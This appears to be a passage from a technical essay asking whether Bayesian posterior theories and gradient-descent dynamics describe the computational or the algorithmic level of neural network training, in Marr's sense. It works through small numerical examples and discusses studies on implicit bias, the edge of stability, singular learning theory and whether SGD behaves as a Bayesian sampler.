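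The data affect the posterior through the likelihood. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits n random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a function wrong on 10 percent of inputs, the chance of fitting 64 examples is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.12 percent. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by a likelihood of this kind, averaged over the five most accurate functions they had at that level. The result followed the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for both values of σ.

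This success creates a problem for treating the posterior as a norm. The two networks face the same task and can express the same functions, and the posterior describes both fairly well. If a learner should compute its own posterior, then both networks roughly do what they should, yet one generalizes badly on simple targets. The σ = 1 network does better because its prior suits those targets, which depends on the targets as well as the network. The posterior formula alone does not determine which prior a learner should have.

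The reviewers disagreed about how much we can learn from such a small network. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one called the setting "extremely unrealistic" and wanted a title that restricted the claim to this network. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learn about magnets from similarly simple models, and that infinitely wide networks gave very similar posteriors. Another reviewer liked the small model but asked for a statistical test of whether the predicted and measured distributions matched. The point about width answers the objection about size well, but it is a weaker answer for large networks that learn their own features.

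For photographs and handwritten digits, the evidence is more indirect because the researchers could not calculate the likelihoods. They found that networks with larger σ or more layers generalized worse, and that random networks with larger σ produced more complex functions. They also say that SGD may add useful biases of its own, and that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from the optimizer's biases. Their result better explains why networks with so many weights generalize at all than why one good network outperforms another.

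### Starting from the training objective

A computational-level theory of neural networks can also start from the task people train them to do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) do this in *Embers of Autoregression* for language models, which are trained mainly to predict the next word in internet text. They compare the approach to biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds and must find them months later, so we would expect them to have good spatial memories, and in experiments they outperform related birds that rely less on stored seeds.

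A language model that predicts text has to find a likely output for a given input. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as finding the output with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

McCoy and colleagues predicted that P(output) would affect a model's answers even on tasks where it should make no difference, such as decoding a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one decoding is correct, but a model may be slightly unsure of it. Suppose it gives the correct sentence a likelihood of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying each likelihood by the sentence's relative frequency gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2, so the wrong sentence has the higher posterior probability.

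They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly with plain instructions and no step-by-step reasoning. The figures below are for 2023 versions of GPT-4 and are now of historical interest. Ku and colleagues report the counting result.

| Task | More probable case | Accuracy | Less probable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the cipher | Ordinary sentence as the answer | 51% | Improbable word sequence as the answer | 13% |
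| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence as the answer | 97% | Improbable word sequence as the answer | 53% |
| Encode the cipher | Ordinary sentence as the input | 21% | Improbable word sequence as the input | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Count letters | Answer is 30 | 97% | Answer is 29 | 17% |

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that any are impossible, so better scores from later models do not refute the analysis. They also state that they are working at Marr's computational level and do not claim that a model calculates a prior and a likelihood, which keeps the process reading separate from the other two.

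The prior in this analysis is a property of internet text, which the model has to predict, so the training objective explains why P(output) is useful. But in the posterior account, the prior is a property of weight settings. The objective of fitting the training data cannot justify that prior, because every function with a nonzero posterior fits the data perfectly.

A defender of the posterior account could reply that McCoy and colleagues also take the architecture into account. Following the psychologist John Anderson, they describe the problem a system solves by its goal, its environment and its computational limits, and they count a language model's architecture as its computational limits. Their predictions also depend on the architecture. An ideal decoder would know exactly which sentence was correct and would ignore how common it was, so the errors in the table come from networks falling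 short of the ideal. But in their analysis the architecture limits how well a model can solve an already defined problem, whereas in the posterior account it helps define what counts as the solution.

### When the weights matter as well as the function

The posterior account also depends on details of the network that don't change which functions it can compute, whereas addition is the same in Arabic and Roman numerals. In the mango network, two weights multiply to give the effect of color, and "softness" has a posterior of 10/18. If a single weight of −1, 0 or 1 replaces these two, the network can still compute the same nine functions, but the posterior of "softness" falls to one third because only one of the single weight's three values is 0.

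The posterior's dependence on the weights does not by itself rule out a computational-level theory. The two mango networks are different learners, and each has a definite posterior that someone could state without mentioning weights. Similarly, gears explain why a cash register adds, but they are not part of the definition of addition. The dependence is a more serious problem for explaining why the computation suits the task, since nothing about mangoes favors 10/18 over one third.

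The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which studies this dependence for models with continuous weights. Its central quantity is the free energy, F = −log P(S), where P(S) now means the average likelihood of the data over the prior on weights, so the free energy is lower when the data are more probable under the model. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits the free energy into two parts, the average training loss under the posterior and the distance from the prior to the posterior. In the example with three functions, the loss is zero and the distance is the 2.30 calculated earlier.

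With many examples, Watanabe's formula gives the free energy approximately:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

L is the average training loss at the best weights, n is the number of examples, λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. In classical statistics, λ would be half the number of weights. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), λ is smaller whenever a curve or surface of weight settings computes the best function. A lower λ means that more of the weight settings near the best ones are almost as good.

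The color path of the mango network, now with continuous weights, is a simple case. If color has no effect on taste and the softness weights are already right, the squared error for a fully brown mango is (w₃ × w₄)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. When both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 5.6 percent of pairs give an error below 0.0001. If the error were w₃² + w₄², only about 0.008 percent would. The learning coefficient is ½, with a multiplicity of 2, for the first error and 1 for the second.

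Daniel Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, described the resulting trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. When the loss near a solution looks like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares, so eight squares give λ = 4 and ten give λ = 5. Suppose the solution with λ = 4 has a loss of 0.10 and the one with λ = 5 has a loss of 0.09. Leaving out the smaller terms, the posterior favors the simpler solution by about 37 to 1 after 100 examples, and the more accurate one by about 22 to 1 after 1,000. The theory therefore predicts that a Bayesian learner can switch quite suddenly from one kind of solution to another as it sees more data.

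Murfet stresses that the formula leaves out terms that could matter in real systems. It also assumes that the network stays fixed while the number of examples grows without limit, whereas practical networks often have very many weights relative to the available data. *Math for AI safety* calls the theory's answer precise for Bayesian prediction but treats its application to gradient descent as an open question.

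The theory is clearly more detailed than Marr's top level in one respect, because it depends on how a network's weights combine. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a version for agents that learn by trial and error, in which the prior on weights adds only a constant to the free energy. The paper notes that this constant can still matter when data are scarce. With plenty of data, only the shape of the loss around each solution remains, and that shape depends on how the weights combine. *Patterning* (2026) accordingly describes the learning coefficient as determining "which algorithm the posterior favors" among solutions with equal loss. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) also connects a program's internal structure to the posterior's behavior, though it calls the coefficient a starting point rather than a complete account.

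A discussion under the post *My impression of singular learning theory* concerns whether this extra detail is useful. The post argues that the theory mostly restates a simpler idea, that functions with many weight settings are more probable. One commenter responds with the example of a network that multiplies two weights. The settings (0, 0) and (0, 1) compute the same function, so counting settings for each function does not distinguish them, but singular learning theory puts more probability near (0, 0). The poster asks why anyone would need to know this to understand generalization. The commenter suggests that it matters if training stops early. For instance, if both weights are off by 0.1, the product is 0.01 near (0, 0) and 0.11 near (0, 1).

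A posterior over functions can serve as the "what" of a computational-level theory, even though its values depend on the weights. When the system is the trained network, a theory that also distinguishes different ways of computing the same function belongs at the algorithmic level. The right level is less clear for the learning process, because it returns a setting of the weights. Someone who counts the weights themselves as the output could say that a posterior over weights describes what training computes, but they would need a reason why training ought to return one setting rather than another that computes exactly the same function.

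### Bayesian models without mechanism

Psychologists have argued about similar problems with Bayesian models of the mind. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected to models that explain behavior by rational inference alone and leave out the mechanism. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) summarizes their proposal as saying that the Bayesian approach should combine abstract computational analysis with constraints from the processes that produce behavior.

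The objection is serious because a free choice of prior can make a Bayesian model fit almost anything. If training returned the three functions in the earlier example 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, someone could choose priors of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 afterwards and match the results perfectly without explaining them.

Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that the position Jones and Love attacked does not exist. They said Bayesian cognitive scientists care a great deal about algorithms, representations and neural circuits, pay attention to the structure of the environment, and compare competing models rigorously. Fernbach and Sloman (2011), in *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater*, agreed that Bayesian models do not reject mechanism, but thought that saying they do obscured some valid criticisms. They wanted computational-level Bayesian models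 to meet the same empirical standards as any other model. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* accepted the call for process constraints but denied that researchers have to choose between abstract and more mechanistic work, since the second builds on the first.

None of these replies justifies choosing a prior to fit the results. The posterior account largely avoids that problem, because researchers can estimate its prior by sampling random weights before training. In the example, they would already have measured 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, so returns of 50, 30 and 20 percent would count against the account. But this protection comes from the network's architecture and the distribution of its weights, which are the kind of mechanistic constraint Jones and Love asked for. If supporters instead derived the prior from the tasks that networks face, they would have a stronger case that the account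 answers Marr's "why", but they would need new evidence that real networks have that prior.

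## Optimization dynamics as an algorithmic-level theory

The posterior account has no variable for training time, and it gives zero probability to every function a network computes before it fits the training data perfectly. The dynamics account describes the path to that fit, predicting what a network learns first, how long this takes and when progress stalls. These predictions are about procedure, so the dynamics account seems to belong at the algorithmic level. But the path also determines which of the many possible solutions the network reaches.

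### Order, plateaus and speed

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the whole course of training for a linear network with one hidden layer. Such a network can only compute linear functions, but its learning is nonlinear because it multiplies weights together. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent components, each with a strength s. In the mango network, the components are softness and color, as long as the two are uncorrelated and vary equally. If the right score is 4 × softness + 1 × color, their strengths are 4 and 1.

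Let a be the product of the two weights that carry a component. If both weights start at the same small value and the steps are very small, then

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Each weight moves at a rate proportional to the other, so a small product grows slowly at first. Growth then speeds up, and it stops when a reaches s. Solving the equation gives the time at which a component that starts at a₀ reaches half its final size:

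t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

Starting from 0.01, softness reaches half its final value at t = 0.75, and color does so at t = 2.30. At t = 1.5, softness has reached 3.99 out of 4, while color has reached 0.17 out of 1.

Smaller starting weights produce a plateau in the loss. If both products start at 0.0001, the half-times are 1.32 and 4.61. The squared errors of the two components add up to 17 at the start and 0.99 at t = 2. The total then falls only to 0.92 by t = 3, because the network has finished learning softness and has barely begun on color. Someone watching the loss during this interval might well stop the run, although the total would fall to 0.003 by t = 6.

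The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that line up with the components. Saxe and colleagues found that it was still a good approximation for small random starting weights. They also found that a tanh network followed similar curves on the same task, though they expected this to depend on the problem. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) all strengthen linear networks' tendency to learn one component at a time.

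None of this conflicts with the posterior account. If training runs long enough, the weight on softness ends at 4 and the weight on color at 1, regardless of which the network learned first. The order of learning is a property of the algorithm, not its result, like the number of comparisons a sorting program makes. But if training stops at t = 1.5, the network computes 3.99 × softness + 0.17 × color, so the function it computes depends on how fast it learned each weight.

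### How an update rule selects a solution

Even after a very long run, the update rule can affect the result when many functions fit the data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for a simple classifier with a score such as

score = u × softness + v × color

A positive score means a good mango and a negative score a bad one. Suppose the two training examples are a good mango that is fully soft and green, and a bad one that is rock hard and half brown (color 0.5). Any positive u with any negative v classifies both correctly. The usual classification losses keep falling as the scores move further from zero, so u and v grow in magnitude without limit. Only their ratio affects which mangoes the classifier accepts.

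Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Here that classifier has v = −2u, which puts both mangoes 0.45 from the boundary. With v = −u, the bad mango would be only 0.35 away. The result holds for every starting point and every step size below a certain limit, even though the loss contains no term for the margin.

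Training converges to this classifier very slowly. With an exponential loss, very small steps and weights that start at zero, v is 1.60 times the size of u at t = 1,000 and 1.80 times at t = 1,000,000. By then the loss has fallen from 2 to 0.000005. This slow convergence may explain why further training helps a classifier that already labels every training example correctly.

A different update rule can produce a different classifier. Sign gradient descent moves every weight by the same amount at each step, however steep the slope. If the weights start at zero, it keeps v = −u throughout training. For a new mango with softness 0.3 and color 0.2, the maximum-margin classifier gives a score of −0.1u and rejects it, while sign gradient descent gives +0.1u and accepts it. This matters in practice because Adam, a popular optimizer for language models, can behave similarly. Adam divides each weight's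 step by a running average of the size of its recent slopes. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) describes earlier proofs that Adam resembles sign gradient descent late in training if the learning rate falls fast enough.

### The edge of stability

In the maximum-margin result, the step size affects only how quickly training converges. In networks with more than one layer, it can also affect which solution training reaches.

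Suppose the mango network has a single training example, a good mango that is fully soft and halfway between green and brown, and all four weights start at 0.5. The network fits this example if the softness coefficient plus half the color coefficient equals 1. Gradient descent with very small steps reaches a softness coefficient of 0.78 and a color coefficient of 0.44. With a step size of 0.6, it cannot settle at that solution.

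The reason is the curvature of the loss, measured here by the sharpness S, which is how quickly the slope changes in the direction where it changes fastest. Near a solution, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom along that direction by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. For this mango, the sharpness at a solution is 2 plus twice the softness coefficient. When the coefficient is 0.78, the sharpness is 3.56, which is greater than 2/0.6, or about 3.33.

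The network therefore bounces from side to side, and softness gradually counts for less relative to color. The bouncing dies out once the softness coefficient is two thirds or slightly less and the color coefficient is two thirds or slightly more. A buyer who accepts scores above 0.5 would reject a hard brown mango after training with tiny steps and accept it after training with large ones. The data, the starting weights and the update rule are the same in both cases. *Rod Flow* (2026) contains a similar two-variable example, in which gradient descent leaves any minimum that is too sharp, while gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, stays there.

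Large networks spend much of their training in this state, which researchers call the edge of stability. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier with a step size of 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 200. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to oscillate and the loss rose, but the sharpness soon dropped below 200 and the oscillation shrank. This cycle repeated for the rest of training, while the loss fell over the long run.

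A third-order approximation of the loss explains why training does not blow up. If the weights oscillate by a distance x along the sharpest direction, their average slope is approximately

slope of the loss + ½ × (average of x²) × slope of the sharpness

Following this average slope downhill lowers the sharpness as well as the loss, and wider oscillations strengthen the effect. Cohen and colleagues use this to describe the average path by a smooth curve, the central flow. They find the average of x² by requiring that the sharpness stay at 2/η. For example, if gradient flow would raise the sharpness at a rate of 3, and a full-strength penalty would lower it at a rate of 6, the factor in front of the penalty must be ½, so the average of x² is 1. In their experiments, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent for thousands of steps, while gradient flow drifted away once the sharpness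 reached 2/η.

Their derivation is informal and covers only training that uses all the data at every step. It also assumes that sharpness tends to rise, which nobody has fully explained. Work in 2026 has filled some of the gaps. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* derives the central flow as the formal limit of gradient descent in a particular regime. *Edge Flow* gives the size of the oscillation its own equation, which reproduces how sharpness first overshoots 2/η and then settles. The central flow leaves out this overshoot because it caps sharpness at 2/η. Simon and colleagues think the role of the learning rate is understood when training uses all the data at once. There is still no full extension to SGD and adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and no general account of how changes in the path affect the finished network.

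*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studies a second way that step size can have a lasting effect, in diagonal linear networks. The mango network is one of these, since each input has its own path. Under gradient flow, the difference between the squares of the two weights on a path never changes, and its starting value affects how strongly training favors solutions that use few inputs. A discrete gradient descent step multiplies this difference by 1 − z², where z is the step size times the slope of the loss with respect to the path's coefficient. One step with z = 0.5 shrinks the difference by 25 percent, while ten steps with z = 0.05 move the weights about as far but shrink it by only about 2.5 percent.

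The shrinkage is often greatest for the inputs that matter most, which puts them at a disadvantage and favors solutions that use more inputs. Another effect of large steps, which Sanyal and colleagues call the drift, can reinforce or reverse this. In one of their examples, a step size of 0.3 gives a sparser solution than 0.4, but they also find cases where large steps recover a sparse solution.

### Whether step size and batch size are implementation

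An update rule is a procedure, so it fits Marr's algorithmic level well. Step size and batch size look more like implementation details, and Hamrick and Mohamed put the whole optimizer at the implementation level. But changing an implementation detail should not change the result, just as a cash register should show the same total however fast the cashier presses the keys. In the mango network, large steps do change the result, so step size is not just an implementation detail there.

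Batch size may pass this test more often. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended Saxe and colleagues' analysis to SGD. The variance of the noise is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. In a two-layer network with accurate labels, the noise on a component is greatest when the component reaches half its final size, and it vanishes once the network has fully learned the component. In their experiments, SGD learned the components in the same order as gradient descent but took longer. Their theory also predicts the same final values. With random errors in the labels, the noise persists and the final values vary around the correct ones.

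This supports what Corlouer and colleagues call the Golden Path hypothesis, that small batches are merely a convenience when every batch contains new examples. They cite experiments in which switching from high to low noise partway through training led convolutional networks and transformers to the same solution as using low noise throughout. However, they also cite a proof that noise favors sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks. Whether batch size is an implementation detail therefore seems to depend on the network and the data, so batch size does not belong to the same one of Marr's levels in every case.

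The update rule is also hard to confine to the algorithmic level. The maximum-margin theorem describes the outcome of training as the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This description specifies a function but not the steps that compute it, much as "addition" describes what a cash register does without mentioning carrying. Theorems about implicit bias therefore describe what training computes as well as how. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) recommend deliberately designing optimizers to give solutions certain properties, as people already do with architectures.

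### The reply that the task was underspecified

A defender of the proposed placement can object that "fit the training data" is an incomplete description of the task. As *A Computational Theory and Semi-Supervised Algorithm for Clustering* (2023) explains, Marr's computational level includes assumptions about the world strong enough to make the solution unique. If the task is to fit the data with the largest possible margin, it has one answer. Gradient descent is one algorithm for finding that answer, and a program that maximizes the margin directly is another. Step size is then an implementation detail, because any value below the limit gives the same classifier in the end.

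The reply is convincing for the maximum-margin result because anyone can state the extra condition before training starts. It gets weaker as the condition depends more on the training run. For diagonal linear networks under gradient flow, the solution minimizes a known function that depends on the starting weights. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends this result to finite step sizes and any number of layers. Training still solves a minimization problem, but the problem now also depends on the step sizes and on every point along the path. The paper bounds this extra dependence, and the bound goes to zero as the step size does. With small steps, the defender can therefore give a good approximate description of the task before training.

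With large steps, the exact description is available only after the run has finished. A description chosen that late could make any procedure count as correct. For example, a cash register that drops the carry correctly computes the function "add without carrying", but it still gives the wrong total whenever a sum needs a carry.

Gronich and Vardi found a case where no suitable condition exists. They considered learning rates that change as t^α in networks with L layers, and asked whether Adam always fits the data while minimizing some fixed function of the weights, or at least ends at a point that meets the usual conditions for such a solution. When α is greater than 1/L − 1/2, the only function that works for linear networks with one unit per layer is a constant, which has the same value for every solution. For wider linear networks, they ruled out every nontrivial convex function, including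 the squared norms theorists usually propose. With four layers, this range of α includes a constant learning rate and any that falls more slowly than t^(−0.25). If the learning rate instead falls faster than t^(−0.75), a fixed margin does describe the result.

Each run with a slowly falling learning rate still maximizes a margin, but how that margin is defined depends on the slopes encountered during the run. Changing the starting weights can therefore change the final classifier even when the data stay the same. This dependence may fade in practice. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), the number of updates, the learning rate, the batch size and weight decay determine how quickly a network stops depending on its starting weights, and optimizers like Adam more readily remove the effect of those weights' scale. These settings therefore still help determine the learned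 function in any run that ends before the dependence has faded.

The edge of stability is an intermediate case, since anyone can calculate 2/η in advance and add "with sharpness no greater than this" to the task. This condition leaves many solutions open, and sharpness depends on the weights as well as the function. The condition also lacks the kind of justification Marr wanted. A limit of 3.33 comes from a step size of 0.6, not from any fact about mangoes, so it gives the buyer no reason to prefer a color coefficient of 0.67 to one of 0.44. If someone chose that step size because they had grounds to think color was a better guide than training with small steps would suggest, the limit would have such a justification, and the step size would be part of the computational-level theory.

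## When gradient descent carries out Bayesian inference and when it does not

If gradient descent is the algorithm that computes the posterior, training should return each function with the probability that the posterior assigns to it. In one small linear model, the frequencies from training match these probabilities exactly, but they no longer match once one weight is updated in larger steps than the other.

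### An exact match in a linear model

The model has two weights and no hidden layer:

score = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

The prior gives each weight an independent standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The usual notation for this is N(0, I). The only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct output 5, so the weights fit if w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The weights that fit form a line, and its most probable point under the prior is (1, 2), the point closest to zero. The posterior is the prior restricted to this line:

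(w₁, w₂) = (1, 2) + z × (2, −1)/√5

where z is a standard normal random number. Moving in the direction (2, −1) does not change the score of the training example.

The slope of the squared error with respect to each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so gradient descent moves the weights only along the direction (1, 2), at right angles to the line. If training starts at (0.5, −1), the score is −1.5, which is 6.5 too low. Adding 1.3 × (1, 2) corrects this, so training ends at (1.8, 1.6). The position along (2, −1) does not change during training. If the starting weights are drawn at random from N(0, I), that position has a standard normal distribution, and the endpoint is exactly a sample from the posterior. For a new input of (1, 0), the score is w₁, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.8 under both the posterior and gradient descent from these random starting weights.

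No step of this procedure applies Bayes' rule, so the match supports the posterior only as a description of what training returns.

### One faster weight

Now suppose we multiply every step for w₁ by 4 and leave the steps for w₂ unchanged, which is like Adam with fixed scaling for each weight. The weights now move in the direction (4, 2). From the same start of (0.5, −1), training adds 0.8125 × (4, 2) and ends at (3.75, 0.625), which fits the example just as well. Over all random starts, the endpoints have a mean of (2.5, 1.25), and the prediction at (1, 0) has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25. The posterior mean and variance of that prediction are still 1 and 0.8, because the prior, the data and the available functions have not changed.

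Changing only the prior does not make the posterior match this learner. The prior N(0, diag(4, 1)) gives the learner's mean of 2.5 at (1, 0), but a posterior variance of 2 rather than the learner's 1.25. To restore the match, the starting weights must also come from N(0, diag(4, 1)). If we write w₁ as 2u, ordinary gradient descent on u moves w₁ four times as fast as ordinary gradient descent on w₁ would, and a standard normal start for u gives w₁ a variance of 4. The faster updates and the wider start together are therefore equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on the rewritten model.

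With the old starting weights, a prior with variances of 2.5 and 0.625 gives a posterior with the right mean and variance for this one example. For a training input of (2, 1), the prior variances would have to be about 3.82 and 0.96, and no normal prior centered at zero works for both inputs. A prior has to be in place before the data arrive, so it can't be changed to suit each input. To match on every possible example, the prior and the starting distribution must both be N(0, diag(4, 1)), or have that covariance scaled by the same factor.

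So the inference that training performs depends partly on the algorithm. Someone who knows the data, the prior and the set of functions still needs the step sizes to work out the result. An engineer who expects w₁ to be large could express this as a prior only by choosing the step sizes and the starting weights together.

### Wide networks

Very wide networks follow the same pattern. In the tangent kernel theory, their weights barely move during training, so the output is almost a linear function of the changes in the weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used this in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* to work out what gradient descent returns in the limit of infinite width, for squared error and random starting weights.

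The answer depends on two functions of a pair of inputs. K(x, x′) is the covariance of the outputs for x and x′ across networks with random starting weights. The tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), measures how much a small training step on x changes the output for x′. With a single training example (x, y), the mean predictions for a new input x* are:

posterior: y × K(x*, x) / K(x, x)

gradient descent: y × Θ(x*, x) / Θ(x, x)

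These formulas also hold for the model with two weights. For the new input (1, 0) and the training input (1, 2), K(x*, x) is 1 and K(x, x) is 5, so the posterior mean is 5 × 1/5 = 1. With the faster weight, the corresponding values of Θ are 4 and 8, so the prediction is 5 × 4/8 = 2.5.

If gradient descent trains only the output layer and leaves the other layers at their random starting values, Θ equals K and the trained networks are exact posterior samples. Lee and colleagues connect this to "sample-then-optimize", an existing method that draws a random function and then trains it to fit the data. If gradient descent trains every layer, the hidden layers also contribute to Θ, and the two kernels are generally no longer proportional. The predictions still have a joint normal distribution, but Lee and colleagues conclude that it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. They mention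 one possible exception, networks with no nonlinearity and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), where one kernel is a multiple of the other.

In the wide limit, the posterior is the computational theory of training the output layer alone. Training the other layers as well changes what training computes, not just how. The resulting distribution is not a posterior under any prior. This is worse for the posterior account than a mismatch with one particular prior, since choosing a different prior would not help. The difference may be small in practice, because a distribution that is not a posterior can still be close to one.

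### Langevin training

It is also possible to design the training procedure so that it samples from a chosen posterior. Langevin training does this by adding weight decay and random noise to gradient descent. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive its long-run behavior from an update that, over a short time dt, is

change in weights = −(γ × weights + slope of the loss) × dt + noise

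Here γ is the strength of the weight decay, and the noise on each weight has variance D × dt. After a long time, the probability of a setting of the weights w is proportional to

exp(−(γ/D) × ‖w‖²) × exp(−(2/D) × loss)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first factor is a normal prior with variance D/(2γ) for each weight. If the loss is half the squared error, the second factor is the likelihood of the data when the correct outputs contain random errors of variance D/2. The noise and the weight decay therefore set the prior, and the starting weights eventually stop mattering.

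In the model with two weights, γ = 0.1 and D = 0.2 give each weight a prior variance of 1 and the output an error variance of 0.1. In the long run, the prediction at (1, 0) has a mean of 0.98 and a variance of 0.80, close to the values for exact data. If we again make the steps for w₁ four times as large, the long-run result now stays the same, provided the noise on w₁ also has four times the variance. If the noise does not change, the mean is still 0.98 but the variance falls to 0.48. With the right noise, many different procedures lead to the same posterior, so Langevin training has the loose coupling that Marr described.

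However, convergence to the posterior can take a very long time. In the direction (1, 2), the training example pulls the weights toward their average position at a rate of 5.1. In the direction (2, −1), only weight decay pulls on them, at a rate of 0.1. If every run starts with both weights at zero and stops at time 1, the average error has almost reached its long-run value, but the variance along (2, −1) is only 18 percent of the posterior's. With weaker weight decay, the gap lasts even longer. A network can therefore fit its data long before it becomes a sample from the posterior, and someone watching the loss would not notice the difference. Helias and colleagues also point out that a theory of the long-run distribution alone cannot address topics that depend on the dynamics, such as transfer learning and the order in which a network sees its examples.

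Theorists accept these limits because the end state of training is much easier to describe than the path to it. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, with feedforward networks, which have separate weights in each layer. For tasks with an input only at the start and a target only at the end, it predicts that a strong enough learning signal will align a recurrent network's hidden representations across time steps, but not a feedforward network's across layers. Bauer and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained with Langevin dynamics, and for a recurrent network learning a wave-shaped output, the match improved with width. These tests don't show whether the results carry over to SGD. Bauer and colleagues call Langevin training a "naive approximation" of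 SGD because it replaces the fluctuations between batches with uncorrelated noise.

### Copy heads and runs that get stuck

A recent theory of transformers shows what can go wrong when people use a posterior to describe training without noise. Attention lets each position in a transformer's input draw on other positions, and a copy head is a piece of attention that passes on the previous symbol. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied how a copy head forms in a network with a single attention layer. The inputs were sequences of 25 symbols from an alphabet of five, and the correct output at each position was the symbol before it.

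Lavie and colleagues derived a posterior over attention patterns and reduced it to two numbers, which measure how much the network attends to all positions equally and how much it attends to the previous position. For softmax attention, the standard kind, the most probable pattern jumps from equal attention to copying at around 300 training sequences. For linear attention, a simplified kind, equal attention appears first and copying then gradually takes over. Networks trained with Adam and with Langevin training both closely matched these predictions. The theory does not describe the path that training takes, because the optimizer follows slopes in the space of weights rather than the slopes of the posterior over attention patterns.

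The agreement with Adam needs explaining, because Adam adds no Langevin noise. Lavie and colleagues obtain their predictions by training the network forever with some noise and then reducing the noise to zero. Ordinary training removes the noise first and then runs for a long time. They explain in an appendix that the two orders can give different results if training gets stuck.

Suppose the loss has two equally wide valleys, with losses of 0 and 0.1, and a ridge between them that rises 0.5 above the higher valley. If the long-run probability is proportional to exp(−loss/T), where the temperature T stands for the amount of noise, then the odds in favor of the lower valley are about 2.7 to 1 at T = 0.1 and 22,000 to 1 at T = 0.01. As T goes to zero, all the posterior probability concentrates in the lower valley. But without noise, a run of gradient descent that starts in the higher valley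 stays there. If 40 percent of the starting points are on that side of the ridge, 40 percent of the runs end there, however long they last. A little noise helps little, because the time needed to cross the ridge grows roughly as exp(0.5/T), which is about 150 at T = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at T = 0.01.

Something similar happened with linear attention, where the test losses of the Adam runs formed two clusters. Lavie and colleagues used only the runs in the lower cluster for their main results. They selected runs by loss, not by attention pattern, so the selection did not guarantee a match with the theory. With softmax attention, every run reached the lowest loss, so they removed none. The Langevin runs are a weaker check than they seem, because each one began from weights that Adam had found. The starting weights would not matter after enough time, but they might in a finite run.

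For linear attention, a single run of Adam does not reliably find the posterior's most probable pattern. The algorithm Lavie and colleagues used was to train ten networks for each amount of data and discard the ones that got stuck.

### How often SGD finds each function

These theories all make special assumptions about the network or the training. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues instead counted how often ordinary training returns each function. Their experiments are several years old and used networks that are small by today's standards, but they remain the most direct test of whether the posterior account describes what training does.

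In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They trained it a million times from random starting weights and stopped each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors. In other settings they trained between 10,000 and a million networks. They defined a network's function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They could not sample the real network's posterior, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process that used the kernel K of an infinitely wide network, and drew a million samples from that.

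For the functions that came up often, the probability under SGD and the posterior probability usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both methods. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, for convolutional and recurrent networks, and for several other optimizers, including Adam.

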